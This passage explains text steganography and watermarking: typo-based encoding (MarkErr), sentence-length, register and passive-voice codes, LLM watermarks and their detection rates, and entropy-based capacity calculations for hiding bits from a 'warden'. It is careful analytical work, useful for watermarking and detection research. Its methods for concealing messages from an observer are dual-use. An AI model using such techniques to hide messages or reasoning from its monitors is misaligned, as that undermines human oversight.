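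Each typo also helps the warden guess which words carry bits. If he sees "ake", he can suspect that one of the words on its correction list carries a bit, and he can misspell all of those words wherever they occur. Topkara suggests adding more typos that carry no bits to mislead him, which protects the watermark but makes the text look even worse.

### The version for secret messages

For secret messages, the program instead looks at the typos that give the right value and picks the one a person is most likely to make. It also gives each typo a penalty, which is higher for less likely typos, and keeps the total below a limit that the user sets. The hidden value depends on the word's exact spelling, not on its group, so a warden who replaces the word with a synonym can flip the bit.

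The sender can forbid changes to important words, such as a date, a salary or a military rank. The receiver doesn't know which words these are, and telling him would require a second message. Topkara solves this with a wet-paper code, which can hide a message even when some words can't be changed and the receiver doesn't know which. A simple version might group three words together and read them as 1 if their values add up to an odd number and 0 if the total is even. Changing any one of the values flips the result, so the sender can leave the salary alone and misspell one of the other words. The receiver adds up all three values in either case.

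### Two sample passages

Topkara illustrates MarkErr with two altered versions of the same three sentences but reports no trial testing whether readers detect this system's changes. The samples alone cannot show whether anyone would notice the errors or how much of the payload would survive correction.

Each version has 85 words and carries 16 bits. That is nearly 190 bits per 1,000 words, compared with four for British and American spellings in the Gettysburg Address and 15 for Murphy and Vogel's small changes of grammar. The watermarked version has nine altered words, close to the eight needed at one typo for every two bits. All nine changes produced dictionary words. For example, "many typos" became "mane typos", "in such texts" became "in suck tests", and "carried out" became "married out".

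The version for secret messages has 18 altered words, including "onlne", "emals", "hsort" and "uatomate". Only one of them, "potion" for "portion", is a dictionary word. This version is supposed to be less noticeable than the other, but it has twice as many errors as the other version, and more errors than hidden bits.

Some of them are also errors few people would make. "Carry" appears twice as "carrsy", "easy" has become "esasy" and "hard" has become "harsd". The likely cause is that Kernighan and colleagues' table of added letters doesn't record where in the word each error occurred. It lists 273 cases of an extra *s* after an *r* and 417 after an *e*, the highest number in the table. An extra *s* is probably most common at the end of a word, but a program that uses only the preceding letter will put one in the middle of "carry".

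Published error rates for human typists vary widely, mainly because some writers correct their mistakes and others don't. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, report about one typo per 2,000 words of Associated Press newswire. Their count leaves out typos that form other dictionary words, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

Uncorrected typing is a fairer comparison for a hasty email. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which typists worked as quickly and accurately as they could without correcting mistakes, and made errors at rates of 1.0 to 3.2 per cent. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues), 37,370 volunteers copied text with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3 per cent.

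Researchers usually calculate such rates per character, so comparing them with MarkErr's requires a conversion. At five characters to a word, 2.3 per cent means up to 11.5 wrong words in every 100, or fewer if some words contain more than one error.

| Text | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|
| MarkErr sample, watermark | 10.6 |
| MarkErr sample, secret message | 21.2 |
| Newswire (Church and Gale) | 0.05 |
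| Typists who did not correct mistakes (earlier studies cited by Dhakal and colleagues) | up to 5–16 |
| Mobile devices (Palin and colleagues) | up to 11.5 |

The watermarked sample has about as many errors as text that volunteers typed on their phones in a copying test. The secret message has more than any of the human groups. The watermarked sample has more than 200 times as many errors as newswire, and the secret message has more than 400 times as many. At newswire's rate, nine typos would be spread over about 18,000 words. MarkErr can't be used at this density in a report or a solicitor's letter. In a chat between friends, the watermarked version might seem normal if judged only by its number of errors, though readers may think less of a writer who makes so many.

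The errors would still give the watermark away because they all produce dictionary words. Most accidental changes to a word produce a non-word, as nearly all of those in the other sample do. Even if half of a typist's slips produced dictionary words, nine in a row would do so only one time in 512. A warden who runs a spelling checker would find no errors, but a person reading the passage would find one in nearly every line.

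### Whether software can correct the errors

MarkErr's claimed resilience depends on how well the warden can correct typos. Topkara assumes that people can easily tell which word the writer meant but that software can't. In 2007, by Topkara's account, no spelling corrector could handle typos that form another dictionary word, except under narrow conditions such as at most one misspelled word per sentence. The formula for h therefore ignores the rest of the sentence. Topkara acknowledges that a warden with a statistical model of word sequences would be harder to confuse, and that the measure of ambiguity would then have to change.

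Earlier research had shown how much the surrounding words help. When Kernighan and colleagues asked three judges to choose between two possible corrections, the judges were very reluctant to decide without seeing a line or two of the text. With that context, each judge agreed with the majority at least 97 per cent of the time, while the program, which had no context, did so in 87 per cent of 332 cases. Church and Gale then improved the program significantly by giving it simple statistics about neighbouring words.

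Context removes most of the ambiguity that MarkErr creates. The typo "ake" has 26 possible corrections when it stands alone, but words such as "lake" and "are" don't fit a message asking a friend to bring something. That leaves a handful of options, such as "cake", "ale", "sake", "axe" and "rake", and "cake" is the most likely if the message is about a birthday. The watermarked sample is just as easy to correct. "Married out inexpensively" must be "carried out", and "much mere extensive" must be "much more extensive". Only "tests" might make a reader hesitate, because "in such tests" is good English, but the previous sentence is about emails, blogs and forums, which shows that the writer meant "texts".

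The damage depends on how accurately the warden corrects the typos. About half of the hidden bits are in words the sender altered, and the rest are in words that already had the right value. If the warden corrects every typo by guessing and nearly always picks a wrong word, each new word still has an even chance of giving the right bit, so about a quarter of all the bits come out wrong. If he restores every original word, about half come out wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin, because the receiver is then reading the text as it was before the sender hid anything in it.

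Between these extremes, a warden who restores a share *r* of the altered words and changes nothing else flips about *r*/2 of the bits. The loss can be greater because the receiver reads the bits in order, so a correction that makes one word start or stop carrying a bit shifts all the later bits by one place.

Language models now routinely use context when they correct text. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven of them on essays by learners of English. The models had to correct grammar, spelling and punctuation without otherwise changing the wording, and the researchers compared their changes with those of human annotators. Gemini 3.1-Pro did best, with detailed instructions and 15 sentences at a time. It scored 78.32 out of 100 on F0.5, which combines precision (the share of a model's changes that are right) with recall (the share of the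 errors that it corrects) and gives more weight to precision. Its precision was 82 per cent, which implies a recall of about 66 per cent.

Recall matters more than precision to a warden trying to destroy a payload, who, unlike a teacher, loses little if a model rewrites good sentences. Asked only to correct all grammatical and spelling errors, Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 71 per cent. Stricter instructions and batches of 15 sentences reduced this to 64 per cent. Large batches in particular made the models leave more sentences unchanged. For Gemini 3.1-Pro, the share left unchanged rose from 34 per cent with one sentence at a time to 51 per cent with 120 together. A warden who checks mail in large batches would therefore miss more typos than one who submits each sentence separately.

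If these recall figures also held for MarkErr's typos, between 32 and 36 per cent of the hidden bits would be wrong. The sender could repeat the payload or add an error-correcting code, but when one bit in three is flipped, even an ideal code needs about 12 hidden bits for each bit of payload. MarkErr's capacity would fall from 190 bits per 1,000 words to about 16, roughly the rate of Murphy and Vogel's grammatical changes, which contain no deliberate errors.

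The real damage is probably greater, because the test essays include many errors in articles, prepositions and tenses, which a good editor may reasonably correct differently from the annotators. Typos such as "onlne" and "hsort" have only one reasonable correction. However, the score covers all kinds of error together, so it doesn't show how often a model repairs a typo that is itself a dictionary word, such as "patty".

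*A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a neural translation system that corrected dictionary-word errors in Spanish clinical texts. Researchers had inserted the errors artificially to imitate real typing mistakes. Other experiments measure how well models understand misspelled text. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) gave nine older and smaller models text with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. On average, the models lost only 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points on tasks such as finding names and working out what a user wants. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reports that every language model researchers had tested lost some accuracy on misspelled text.

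Software has much more trouble with a wrong word that fits its sentence. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested whether recent language models could find factual errors in human writing, where one word was wrong but the sentence still made sense. The best model reached an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, of 52 per cent for identifying the wrong words. The models had more difficulty with 147 errors taken from published corrections. These errors were not typos, but a typo can also produce a wrong word that fits. If "Meet me at the bank" becomes "Meet me at the tank", a model with no information about the meeting has no evidence that "tank" is wrong.

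A sender could try to use only typos of this kind, but they would also mislead the recipient of an ordinary-looking email, who would go to the tank. Topkara's argument for resilience depends on typos that people can correct and software can't. As language models get better at using context, fewer typos meet both conditions. The typos that models still miss are increasingly those that also mislead human readers. These change the meaning of the text, so they are no longer carrier sites.

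Correcting typos is also an easy defence to apply to everybody's mail. A warden who rewords a letter may annoy an innocent writer, but few people object when software changes "onlne" to "online". The writer's own phone may correct the typo before the letter reaches the warden.

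## Register and sentence length

Spelling checkers and copy-editors work mostly on single words and punctuation marks. They usually leave a correct sentence alone, whether it is long or short, active or passive, friendly or stiff. A writer can hide bits in these properties too, without misspelling anything.

Register is the variety of language that people use in a particular kind of situation. A plumber might tell a customer, "We think you should replace the pipe soon, because it's getting worse." A surveyor's report might give the same advice as "Prompt replacement of the pipe is recommended in view of continuing deterioration." The plumber's sentence has three pronouns ("we", "you" and "it"), a contraction, a verb of thinking and a subordinate clause that begins with "because". The surveyor's has none of these, but it has a passive verb and two nominalisations, which are nouns made from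 verbs or adjectives ("replacement" and "deterioration").

Biber counted 67 features, including contractions, in speech and writing. He then used factor analysis, which finds the counts that rise and fall together, to derive six dimensions of register. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, use these dimensions to compare people with language models. The first dimension runs from "involved" to "informational". Involved text has many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, short words and verbs such as "assume" and "believe", while informational text has many nouns. Another dimension separates stories, which use past tenses and third-person pronouns, from texts such as contracts. Passives count mainly towards a dimension from abstract to non-abstract, and nominalisations towards one from explicit to situation-dependent reference.

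The 67 features vary together, so they don't give a sender 67 independent choices. "You're advised that implementation of the restructuring isn't anticipated" is grammatical, but hardly anyone would use contractions with such formal nouns. A sender who wants the text to look natural has to change several features at once, and may encode only one bit by doing so.

Changing the register can also change the meaning. The surveyor's sentence doesn't show who recommends the new pipe, which could matter in a dispute about the bill. A friend who suddenly switches to that register will seem annoyed.

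### Odd and even word counts

The simplest way to use a whole sentence is to count its words. Suppose an odd number stands for 1 and an even number for 0:

| Sentence | Words | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors arrived on Monday. | 5 | 1 |
| They asked for the travel receipts. | 6 | 0 |
| Nobody could find the box. | 5 | 1 |

The three sentences carry the bits 101. If an editor changes the middle one to "They asked for all the travel receipts", it has seven words and the receiver reads 111. Joining the first two sentences does more damage. "The auditors arrived on Monday and asked for the travel receipts" has eleven words, so the receiver gets 11 instead of 101, and every later bit moves up one place.

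The code has an advantage over spelling variants, because ordinary prose contains about as many sentences with an odd number of words as with an even number. An encrypted payload has about as many ones as zeros, so hiding it hardly changes the mix. The sender has to change only about half the sentences, usually by adding or dropping one word, such as "that" in "She said that she would come". English has plenty of these optional words, and the average sentence length stays almost the same.

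Some edits preserve the bit. Replacing one word with another doesn't change the word count, and turning an active sentence into a full passive usually adds two words, a form of "be" and "by", so an odd count stays odd. But expanding "don't" to "do not" adds one word and flips the bit. The sender and receiver also have to agree on whether "decision-making" is one word or two.

A sender could make the code more robust by using sentences of under 12 words for 0 and sentences of over 20 words for 1. Adding a word to a sentence would then rarely affect the bit it carries. But the text would contain no sentences of 12 to 20 words, which are common in ordinary prose, and a warden who plotted the lengths would see the gap.

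### Spreading one bit over many sentences

A bit can instead lie in the proportion of sentences that have some property. Suppose that one sentence in five in a company's reports is passive. In 60 sentences the receiver expects 12 passives. If the sender rewrites active sentences until there are 24, the receiver can detect the excess with a chi-square test, which compares the observed numbers O with the expected numbers E:

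χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here the sum has one term for the passive sentences and one for the active ones, so χ² = (24 − 12)²/12 + (36 − 48)²/48 = 12 + 3 = 15. A value this high would occur by chance about once in 9,000 such texts. If an editor then turns some of the passives back into active sentences, the signal weakens gradually:

| Passives the editor reverses | Passives left | χ² | Probability of a value this high by chance |
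|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 15.0 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 21 | 8.4 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 18 | 3.75 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

One edit can destroy a bit stored as an odd or even word count. With this method, an editor has to undo half of the sender's changes before the signal drops to a level that one unmarked text in twenty would reach, but the sender has to rewrite a dozen sentences to hide a single bit.

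Topkara developed this idea into Enigmark, a watermarking system described in the same thesis as MarkErr. It uses yes-or-no features that a program can check in each sentence, such as whether the sentence is passive, contains a double negative or includes a word from a certain list. For each bit, one feature selects which sentences to use, and a different feature of those sentences carries the bit.

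Sender and receiver choose the features by feeding the key, the bit's position and its value into the same random selection, which gives one pair of features for 0 and another for 1. To hide a 1 in the seventh position, the sender might have to make passives unusually common among sentences that contain a word from a secret list. The pair for a 0 in that position might involve double negatives. The receiver calculates χ² for both pairs and reads the bit as the value whose pair gives the stronger signal. In the 60-sentence example, the receiver would usually still read the bit correctly after six reversals, because the χ² of an untouched pair exceeds 3.75 only about 5 per cent of the time.

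The sender can strengthen a bit by rewriting a selected sentence so that it has the message-carrying feature. If grammar doesn't allow that, the sender can replace the secret-list word with a synonym so that the sentence no longer counts. A sentence may help to carry several bits. At each step the program finds the bit with the weakest signal and looks for a change that strengthens it, giving priority to changes that a warden could undo only by damaging the text more than the sender did. The program continues until it reaches a limit on total distortion, even if the message is already readable, so that further changes by the warden are likely to spoil the text.

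The order of the sentences doesn't matter, since only proportions count. The code survives if a warden shuffles sentences, deletes some or inserts a moderate number of new ones, whereas any of these changes would scramble a word-count code. He could instead make every passive sentence active, but Topkara argues that this would take a lot of work, change the style noticeably and sometimes go wrong. For example, "A party must be held by April" could mean that April is the deadline or the host.

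The receiver has to know the expected proportion, which is hard to estimate. Topkara gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who tended to use double negatives such as "this is not insignificant". If a text quotes him at length and the secret list contains psychological terms, the selected sentences will have more double negatives than expected, even with no hidden message. The company reports have the same problem if the sections on accidents use more passives than the sections on sales.

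### The trial on Reuters sentences

Topkara tested the rewriting step on 1,804 sentences from Reuters news stories of 1996 and 1997. The program used the XTAG parser to work out each sentence's structure, changed that structure, and used RealPro to turn the result back into words. In one case it changed "the democratic party has denied the allegations" to "the allegations have been denied by the democratic party". The trial used only two kinds of change.

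| Change | Sentences it could apply to | Grammatical results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 54 | 20 | 37% |
| Passive to active | 24 | 11 | 46% |

The two changes applied to 78 sentences, or about 4 per cent of the total, and gave 31 grammatical results. Topkara counted a grammatical result as a success even if it no longer had the original meaning. "Presidential elections must be held by october", for example, became "october had to hold presidential elections". There were therefore fewer than 31 usable carrier sites. The sample also favoured the system, because it included only sentences that the parser could handle.

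Running the sentences through the parser and RealPro changed them even when Topkara wasn't hiding anything. Topkara compared the results with the originals using BLEU, a machine translation score based on matching sequences of words. Identical texts score 1, and these scored 0.47 for sequences of up to four words. Some of the changes were harmless, such as "now they are just attractive" becoming "they are now just attractive". But accidental rearrangements can disturb the proportions that the system is meant to control.

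The low numbers come partly from the software. Topkara calls the system partial and says that, to simplify the programming, the two changes worked on only a narrow range of sentences. Today's language models can rewrite many more sentences fluently, but grammar would still limit them, since some sentences, such as "I run every morning", have no passive. At the rate of twelve changes per bit in the example above, 31 changes in 1,804 sentences would carry two bits, or a few more if some sentences were used for several bits.

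### Marking style as a model writes

A language model can produce the required features as it writes, so nobody has to edit the sentences afterwards. Niess and Kern (2024) built a watermark that works this way in *Stylometric Watermarks for Large Language Models*. It marks a text as the work of a particular model but carries no message.

Their system uses the meaning of each sentence to set the pattern for the next. A classifier assigns the sentence to a topic, which determines a letter and one of 11 categories of words linked to a sense or a part of the body. The system then makes the model more likely to start the next sentence with that letter and to use words from that category, such as "smells funny" instead of "looks funny". The detector repeats the classification and counts how often the text follows the pattern. If every letter were equally likely, an unmarked sentence would start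 with the chosen letter one time in 26, and three or more matches in ten sentences would happen by chance in about one text in 180.

Niess and Kern tested the method on 156 prompts with Mistral 7B, a small open model. They report false positive and false negative rates of 0.02 for replies of more than three sentences. These rates are shares of all the replies, about half of which were marked, so the detector missed about 4 per cent of the marked replies and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the unmarked ones. It flagged no unmarked reply of more than six sentences. After automatic translation into Spanish and back, the detector needed about seven sentences for similar confidence.

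The detector found about 92 per cent of the marked replies from the first letters alone and about 13 per cent from the sense words alone. But the letters can damage the prose. One marked reply about motor racing contains the sentence "Ving and rallycross are popular forms of motorsport", presumably because the pattern required a V. Niess and Kern list sentence length among the features a watermark could use, but they didn't test it.

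The detector multiplies the probability for the letters by the probability for the sense words and flags a text if the product is below 0.05. If the two probabilities are independent and evenly distributed, this gives a false alarm about 20 per cent of the time, not 5 per cent. The rate on real text may also differ because sentences start with T far more often than with X. An assessor should therefore use the false-alarm rate measured on ordinary text of the same kind.

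*Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Niess and Kern, 2024) describes a second system, which adds the red-green watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each word or piece of a word determines a random division of the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model favours the green half when choosing the next one. A marked text therefore has more green words than chance would produce. With the Llama 3.1 8B model and a medium-strength mark, the detector found 83 per cent of texts marked with red-green alone and 97.75 per cent of those marked with all three features. Letters and red-green together reached 95.75 per cent and disturbed the model's usual choice of words less than all three did.

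The detector wrongly flagged between 0.34 and 2.42 per cent of human texts, depending on the model and the strength of the mark. The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 98 per cent, and 95 per cent after paraphrase, but the two figures were measured at different strengths. At medium strength, the rate after paraphrase was 82.5 per cent.

A red-green watermark does the most harm where only one word fits, as after "Barack", when the next word is almost certainly "Obama". Two newer watermarks use grammar to decide where to mark a text. *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (2025) describes one of them, STELA, which makes the mark stronger the more freedom the grammar leaves.

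*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) presents LUNA, which estimates this freedom from the parts of speech that can come next. The estimates come from a collection of texts, so anyone can publish and check them, and the detector doesn't need the model. In tests on six languages and two kinds of text, LUNA achieved an AUROC above 0.99 in most settings with hardly any loss of fluency. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The number of false alarms also depends on where the user sets the threshold. Both systems put the mark in the choice of words, so the results don't show how well register or sentence length would carry a bit.

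### How the style of models differs from that of people

A receiver or warden who looks for an excess of passives must know how many to expect, and that number depends on whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six language models about the first 500 words of each of 12,000 human texts, from podcasts to academic papers. They asked the models for 500 more words in the same style and compared the result with what the human author had written next.

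GPT-4o used participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations 2.1 times as often, and passives that don't name the agent about half as often. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. The differences seem to come mainly from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer questions and carry out tasks. The base versions of Llama 3, which lacked this training, used most features at nearly human rates.

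Milička and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 16 models and British texts. Most models moved towards the informational end of Biber's first dimension and towards explicit reference. The second parts of the human texts were also more informational than the first parts, by 1.5 points on average. The base version of Llama 3.1 differed from the human continuations about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those texts all scored nearly the same on two of the dimensions, whatever the original was like.

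Style changed systematically with the prompt but not with the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When GPT-3.5 received the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with a short prompt. The shifts were also much larger in Czech than in English. An assessor therefore needs baseline rates for the particular model, prompt and language.

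The models in these two studies are now old, but newer work finds similar habits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with help from language models had 50 per cent fewer pronouns and 33 per cent more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Models asked to make only minimal edits to existing essays still removed 31 to 56 per cent of the pronouns, while human editors typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. Even a model asked only to tidy the text could therefore damage a register code that relies on "I" and "you".

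The gap is smaller in scientific prose. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that LLMs used more negations and adverbial clauses while people used more conjunctions, but that a statistical model built on such features accounted for only 5.6 per cent of the variation between the two groups. One likely reason is that scientific papers were already formal and full of nouns.

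Evidence on sentence length is thinner. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared reviews of research papers by people and by 12 models, using the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a measure of reading difficulty:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Human reviews scored 13.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.7 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 25.4. Llama used more long words than the human reviewers, and its sentences were unusually long. Sentence length alone would explain the difference between their scores only if Llama's sentences had about 32 more words each, so the true gap in sentence length is smaller than that. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* found that the number of words per sentence depended on the combination of author and creative style, so no single human or machine average can serve as a baseline.

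Studies differ on whether people or models use a more varied vocabulary. The human reviewers repeated words less than any of the models did, but their reviews were also shorter, and the measure used (different words divided by total words) tends to fall as a text gets longer. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* used a measure less sensitive to length, and in its largest group of texts the models' vocabulary was about twice as varied as the human writers'. A model can have a wide vocabulary and still build its sentences in much the same way each time.

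Bits hidden in register are easier to detect when the writer's style varies little from page to page. Suppose 10 to 30 per cent of the sentences on a person's pages are passive, depending on the subject and the writer's mood. A page with 28 per cent would be unremarkable from that person, but it would stand out from a model whose pages always have 18 to 22 per cent. The model's steadier style also makes a small excess easier for the receiver to detect, so the sender needs fewer changes for each bit. But a warden who has samples of the model's ordinary writing can detect that excess just as easily once he tests the right feature.

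## Calculating how many bits a text can carry

A sender avoids such an excess by using each form as often as the writer ordinarily does, but this reduces the payload. Encrypted bits are about half ones and half zeros, so a sender who copies them directly into the contraction sites will contract about half the time. If the writer normally contracts 70 per cent of the time, the sender has to give up some patterns of contracted and full forms to match that rate.

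Ten contraction sites allow 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits. Only 120 of these have exactly seven short forms, and log₂ 120 is about 6.9 bits. Insisting on exactly seven is stricter than necessary, since the writer's own count would vary from text to text, but the strictness costs less as the number of sites grows. With 100 sites and exactly 70 short forms, the limit is about 85 bits, or 0.85 per site. In very long texts it approaches the binary entropy of the baseline rate p, which is the capacity of a site whose rate must not change:

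h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Baseline rate of the commoner form | Bits per site | Sites needed for the 30 bits of "Berlin" (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 31 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 34 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 64 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 371 |

A preference of 60 to 40 barely reduces the capacity, but a preference of 99 to 1 removes more than nine-tenths of it. Someone who counts sites without checking the rates will therefore overestimate capacity most where the writer has firm habits.

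### Cachin's definition of security

In 1998 Christian Cachin defined what it means for a hidden message to leave no statistical trace. Imagine a list of every text the writer might send. Let P_c(x) be the probability of text x when there is no payload, and P_s(x) its probability when there is one. Cachin's measure, in the form Yan and colleagues give, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

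D(P_c ‖ P_s) = Σ P_c(x) log₂ (P_c(x) / P_s(x))

The sum is zero only if every text is exactly as likely with a payload as without one. Cachin calls such a system "perfectly secure" because even a warden with unlimited computing power could only guess.

At a given contraction site, the writer uses the short form with probability 0.7, while a sender who ignores that baseline uses it with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits per site. If the sites are independent, this adds up to about 12 bits over 100 sites. An innocent text of that length would typically be about 3,700 times as likely under the writer's real habits as under the sender's even split, so the warden could tell the two apart with some confidence.

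The sender gained the same 0.12 bits by ignoring the baseline, since 1 − h(0.7) = 0.12. When the sender fills a two-way site with random bits, each bit of payload beyond the entropy limit gives the warden one bit of evidence.

Cachin's definition applies to the whole text, so a sender who keeps the contractions at 70 per cent but doubles the number of commas has not met it. Most real systems cannot meet it, because ordinary encryption produces bits that look random only to somebody without the key and without unlimited time. Hopper and colleagues proposed a weaker version in 2002, which requires only that no program with a realistic running time can distinguish text with hidden bits from ordinary text noticeably better than by guessing.

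### Shaping random bits to fit a baseline

To keep the rate at 70 per cent, the sender must turn an even mixture of ones and zeros into an uneven mixture of long and short forms. Compression software does the opposite, turning uneven data into bits that look random. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender who knows the probabilities of ordinary covers can therefore run the payload through a decompressor, and the receiver can recover it by compressing what arrives.

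A Huffman code, which gives common items short codes and rare items long ones, does this for two contraction sites at a time:

| Next payload bits | First site | Second site | Frequency with a random payload | Frequency in the writer's own prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | short | short | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | short | long | 25% | 21% |
| 110 | long | short | 12.5% | 21% |
| 111 | long | long | 12.5% | 9% |

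The payload 010111 splits into 0, 10 and 111, so the six sites become short, short, short, long, long, long. On average the code hides 1.75 bits per pair of sites, or 0.875 per site, and 69 per cent of the forms are short. The match isn't perfect, because the first site of a pair is short 75 per cent of the time and the second only 62.5 per cent.

The mismatch can be much worse for rare words. Chang and Clark illustrate Huffman coding with the sentence "We finish the charitable project", where the last word could also be "task", "labor" or "undertaking". They assume probabilities of 69, 25, 5 and 1 per cent. With a random payload, the Huffman code would select "undertaking" one time in eight, more than twelve times as often as it should. A block code, which gives each of the four words a two-bit number, would select it one time in four. The block code hides 2 bits and the Huffman code 1.75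 on average, but the entropy of the four probabilities is only 1.15 bits, and any payload above that comes from using rare words too often.

Arithmetic coding gets closer to the limit by treating the whole text as one group. It reads the payload as a binary fraction, so a payload that begins 0110 is a number between 0.375 and 0.4375. The sender assigns the left 70 per cent of the line from 0 to 1 to the short form and the rest to the long form. The number lies in the left part, so the first site takes the short form. The sender then divides that part in the same proportions for the second site, and so on. Here the second site also takes the short form and the third takes the long form, which narrows the range to 0.343–0.49. The receiver makes the same divisions and can read each bit once the range is narrow enough to determine it.

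A short form leaves 70 per cent of the previous stretch and so conveys −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits, while a long form leaves 30 per cent and conveys 1.74 bits. With seven short forms for every three long ones, the average is 0.88 bits per form, which is h(0.7). The sender and receiver must use the same rate, because a receiver who assumes 65 per cent will divide the line in the wrong places and soon recover the wrong bits.

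### Sites that depend on each other

Adding up h(p) over all sites is correct only if each choice is independent of the others. For example, five words with British and American forms allow 32 patterns, but a consistent writer uses only two, all British or all American, so the five words together hold at most 1 bit. Even that bit is available only if the warden doesn't know which country's spelling to expect. If he has seen the writer's earlier letters and knows that they contain one American form in every hundred such words, the capacity is 5 × h(0.01), or 0.4 bits.

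Other choices depend on each other less strongly. A writer may use many contractions in a friendly paragraph and hardly any in a stern one, so one short form makes the next more likely. Suppose 70 per cent of forms are short overall, but 85 per cent are short when the previous form was short. The rate after a long form must then be 35 per cent to keep the overall rate at 70. Each site after the first has a capacity of 0.7 × h(0.85) + 0.3 × h(0.35), or 0.71 bits, instead of the 0.88 bits it would have if the choices were independent.

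A sender who gets the overall rate right but ignores these runs will still leave a trace. Only 58 per cent of neighbouring sites in the sender's version would have the same form, compared with 79 per cent in the writer's own prose.

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich say in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* that real systems often fail because their designers wrongly assume the systems can sample ordinary text. The paper models text as a process in which each new piece depends on the current state, and shows that knowing too little about past states can have catastrophic results.

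The calculation for a given text should add up the bits at each site, using the rate of each option given all the text before it. A language model can estimate these rates, for instance by giving the probabilities of "don't" and "do not" at the point where the writer has to choose. But a model's rates differ from a person's, so its estimates need checking against other prose by the same writer.

### A worked example of 1,000 words

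The counts and rates below are assumptions about an informal 1,000-word text, chosen to show the calculation. They aren't measurements of any genre.

| Feature | Assumption | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 12 sites, 70% short | 10.6 |
| Optional commas | 8 sites, 60% with a comma | 7.8 |
| British or American spelling | 5 sites, one consistent choice | 1 |
| Sentence lengths | 50 sentences, odd or even at will | 50 |
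| Typing errors | 1% of words | 81 |
| Total | | 150 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the total is in typing errors and sentence lengths, and the assumptions behind those two figures are also the least realistic.

The figure for contractions assumes the same rate at all 12 sites. If this writer contracts 95 per cent of the time at six of them, where the contraction is "don't" or "it's", and 45 per cent at the other six, the average is still 70 per cent, but the capacity is 6 × h(0.95) + 6 × h(0.45), or 7.7 bits. Averaging the rates before applying the formula overstates the capacity whenever the rates differ. The same correction applies to commas, which are more common after long opening phrases than after short ones. With rates of 30 per cent at four sites and 90 per cent at the other four, the eight comma sites hold 5.4 bits instead of 7.8. The capacity of spelling falls from 1 bit to 0.4 if the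 warden knows the writer's habit.

Sentence lengths give 50 bits only if every sentence has an odd and an even version that are equally natural. Many sentences have no word that can be added or dropped. Suppose 30 of the 50 have room for an optional word such as "that", and this writer includes it 80 per cent of the time. The mixture of odd and even lengths would look normal whatever the sender did, but a warden could count the optional words. Keeping to the usual 80 per cent limits the payload to 30 × h(0.8), or about 22 bits. The receiver can't tell which sentences the sender was able to change, so the sender also needs something like Topkara's wet-paper code. Because expanding a contraction adds a word, the sender has to choose the contractions before adjusting the lengths.

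The 81 bits for typing errors come from their positions alone, since 1,000 × h(0.01) is 81. This is about eight bits per error, compared with fewer than two in MarkErr's watermarked sample, because each error could have fallen in any of 1,000 places. The choice of error, such as "teh" or "hte", could add more.

The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to mistype every word, though "accommodation" is easier to mistype than "a". It also assumes that the receiver recognises every error and that nobody corrects any. An error rate of 1 per cent is far too high for checked prose. At the newswire rate of one typo in 2,000 words, the positions of the typos hold only 6 bits.

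With all five corrections, the total falls from 150 bits to about 41. The number of sites also varies with the subject. Chang and Clark expect a storybook to contain more replaceable words than a car repair manual, which is full of technical terms, but they knew of no study that tested how the type of cover text affects such systems in practice. Wilson (2016) hid messages in tweets and argues in *Hashing, Pooling and Coding* that good steganography needs noisy covers, and that tweets are noisy because they are full of typing and spelling errors. In entropy terms, a noisy source is one whose choices are hard to predict.

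### What the bits are worth

At five bits per letter, 41 bits hold eight letters, enough to give a time such as "midnight" but not a place as well. The idealised 150 bits would hold 30 letters. If the sender uses only contractions, commas and spelling, the corrected figures give 13.5 bits, enough for two letters.

Thirteen bits are plenty for tracing a leak, because they distinguish 8,192 recipients. A tracer can also worry less about baseline rates, since each recipient normally sees only one copy and may have no reason to count its commas. Each of the 12 contraction sites and 8 comma sites could then carry a full bit. The resulting 20 bits are enough for about a million different copies, although some would read a little oddly.

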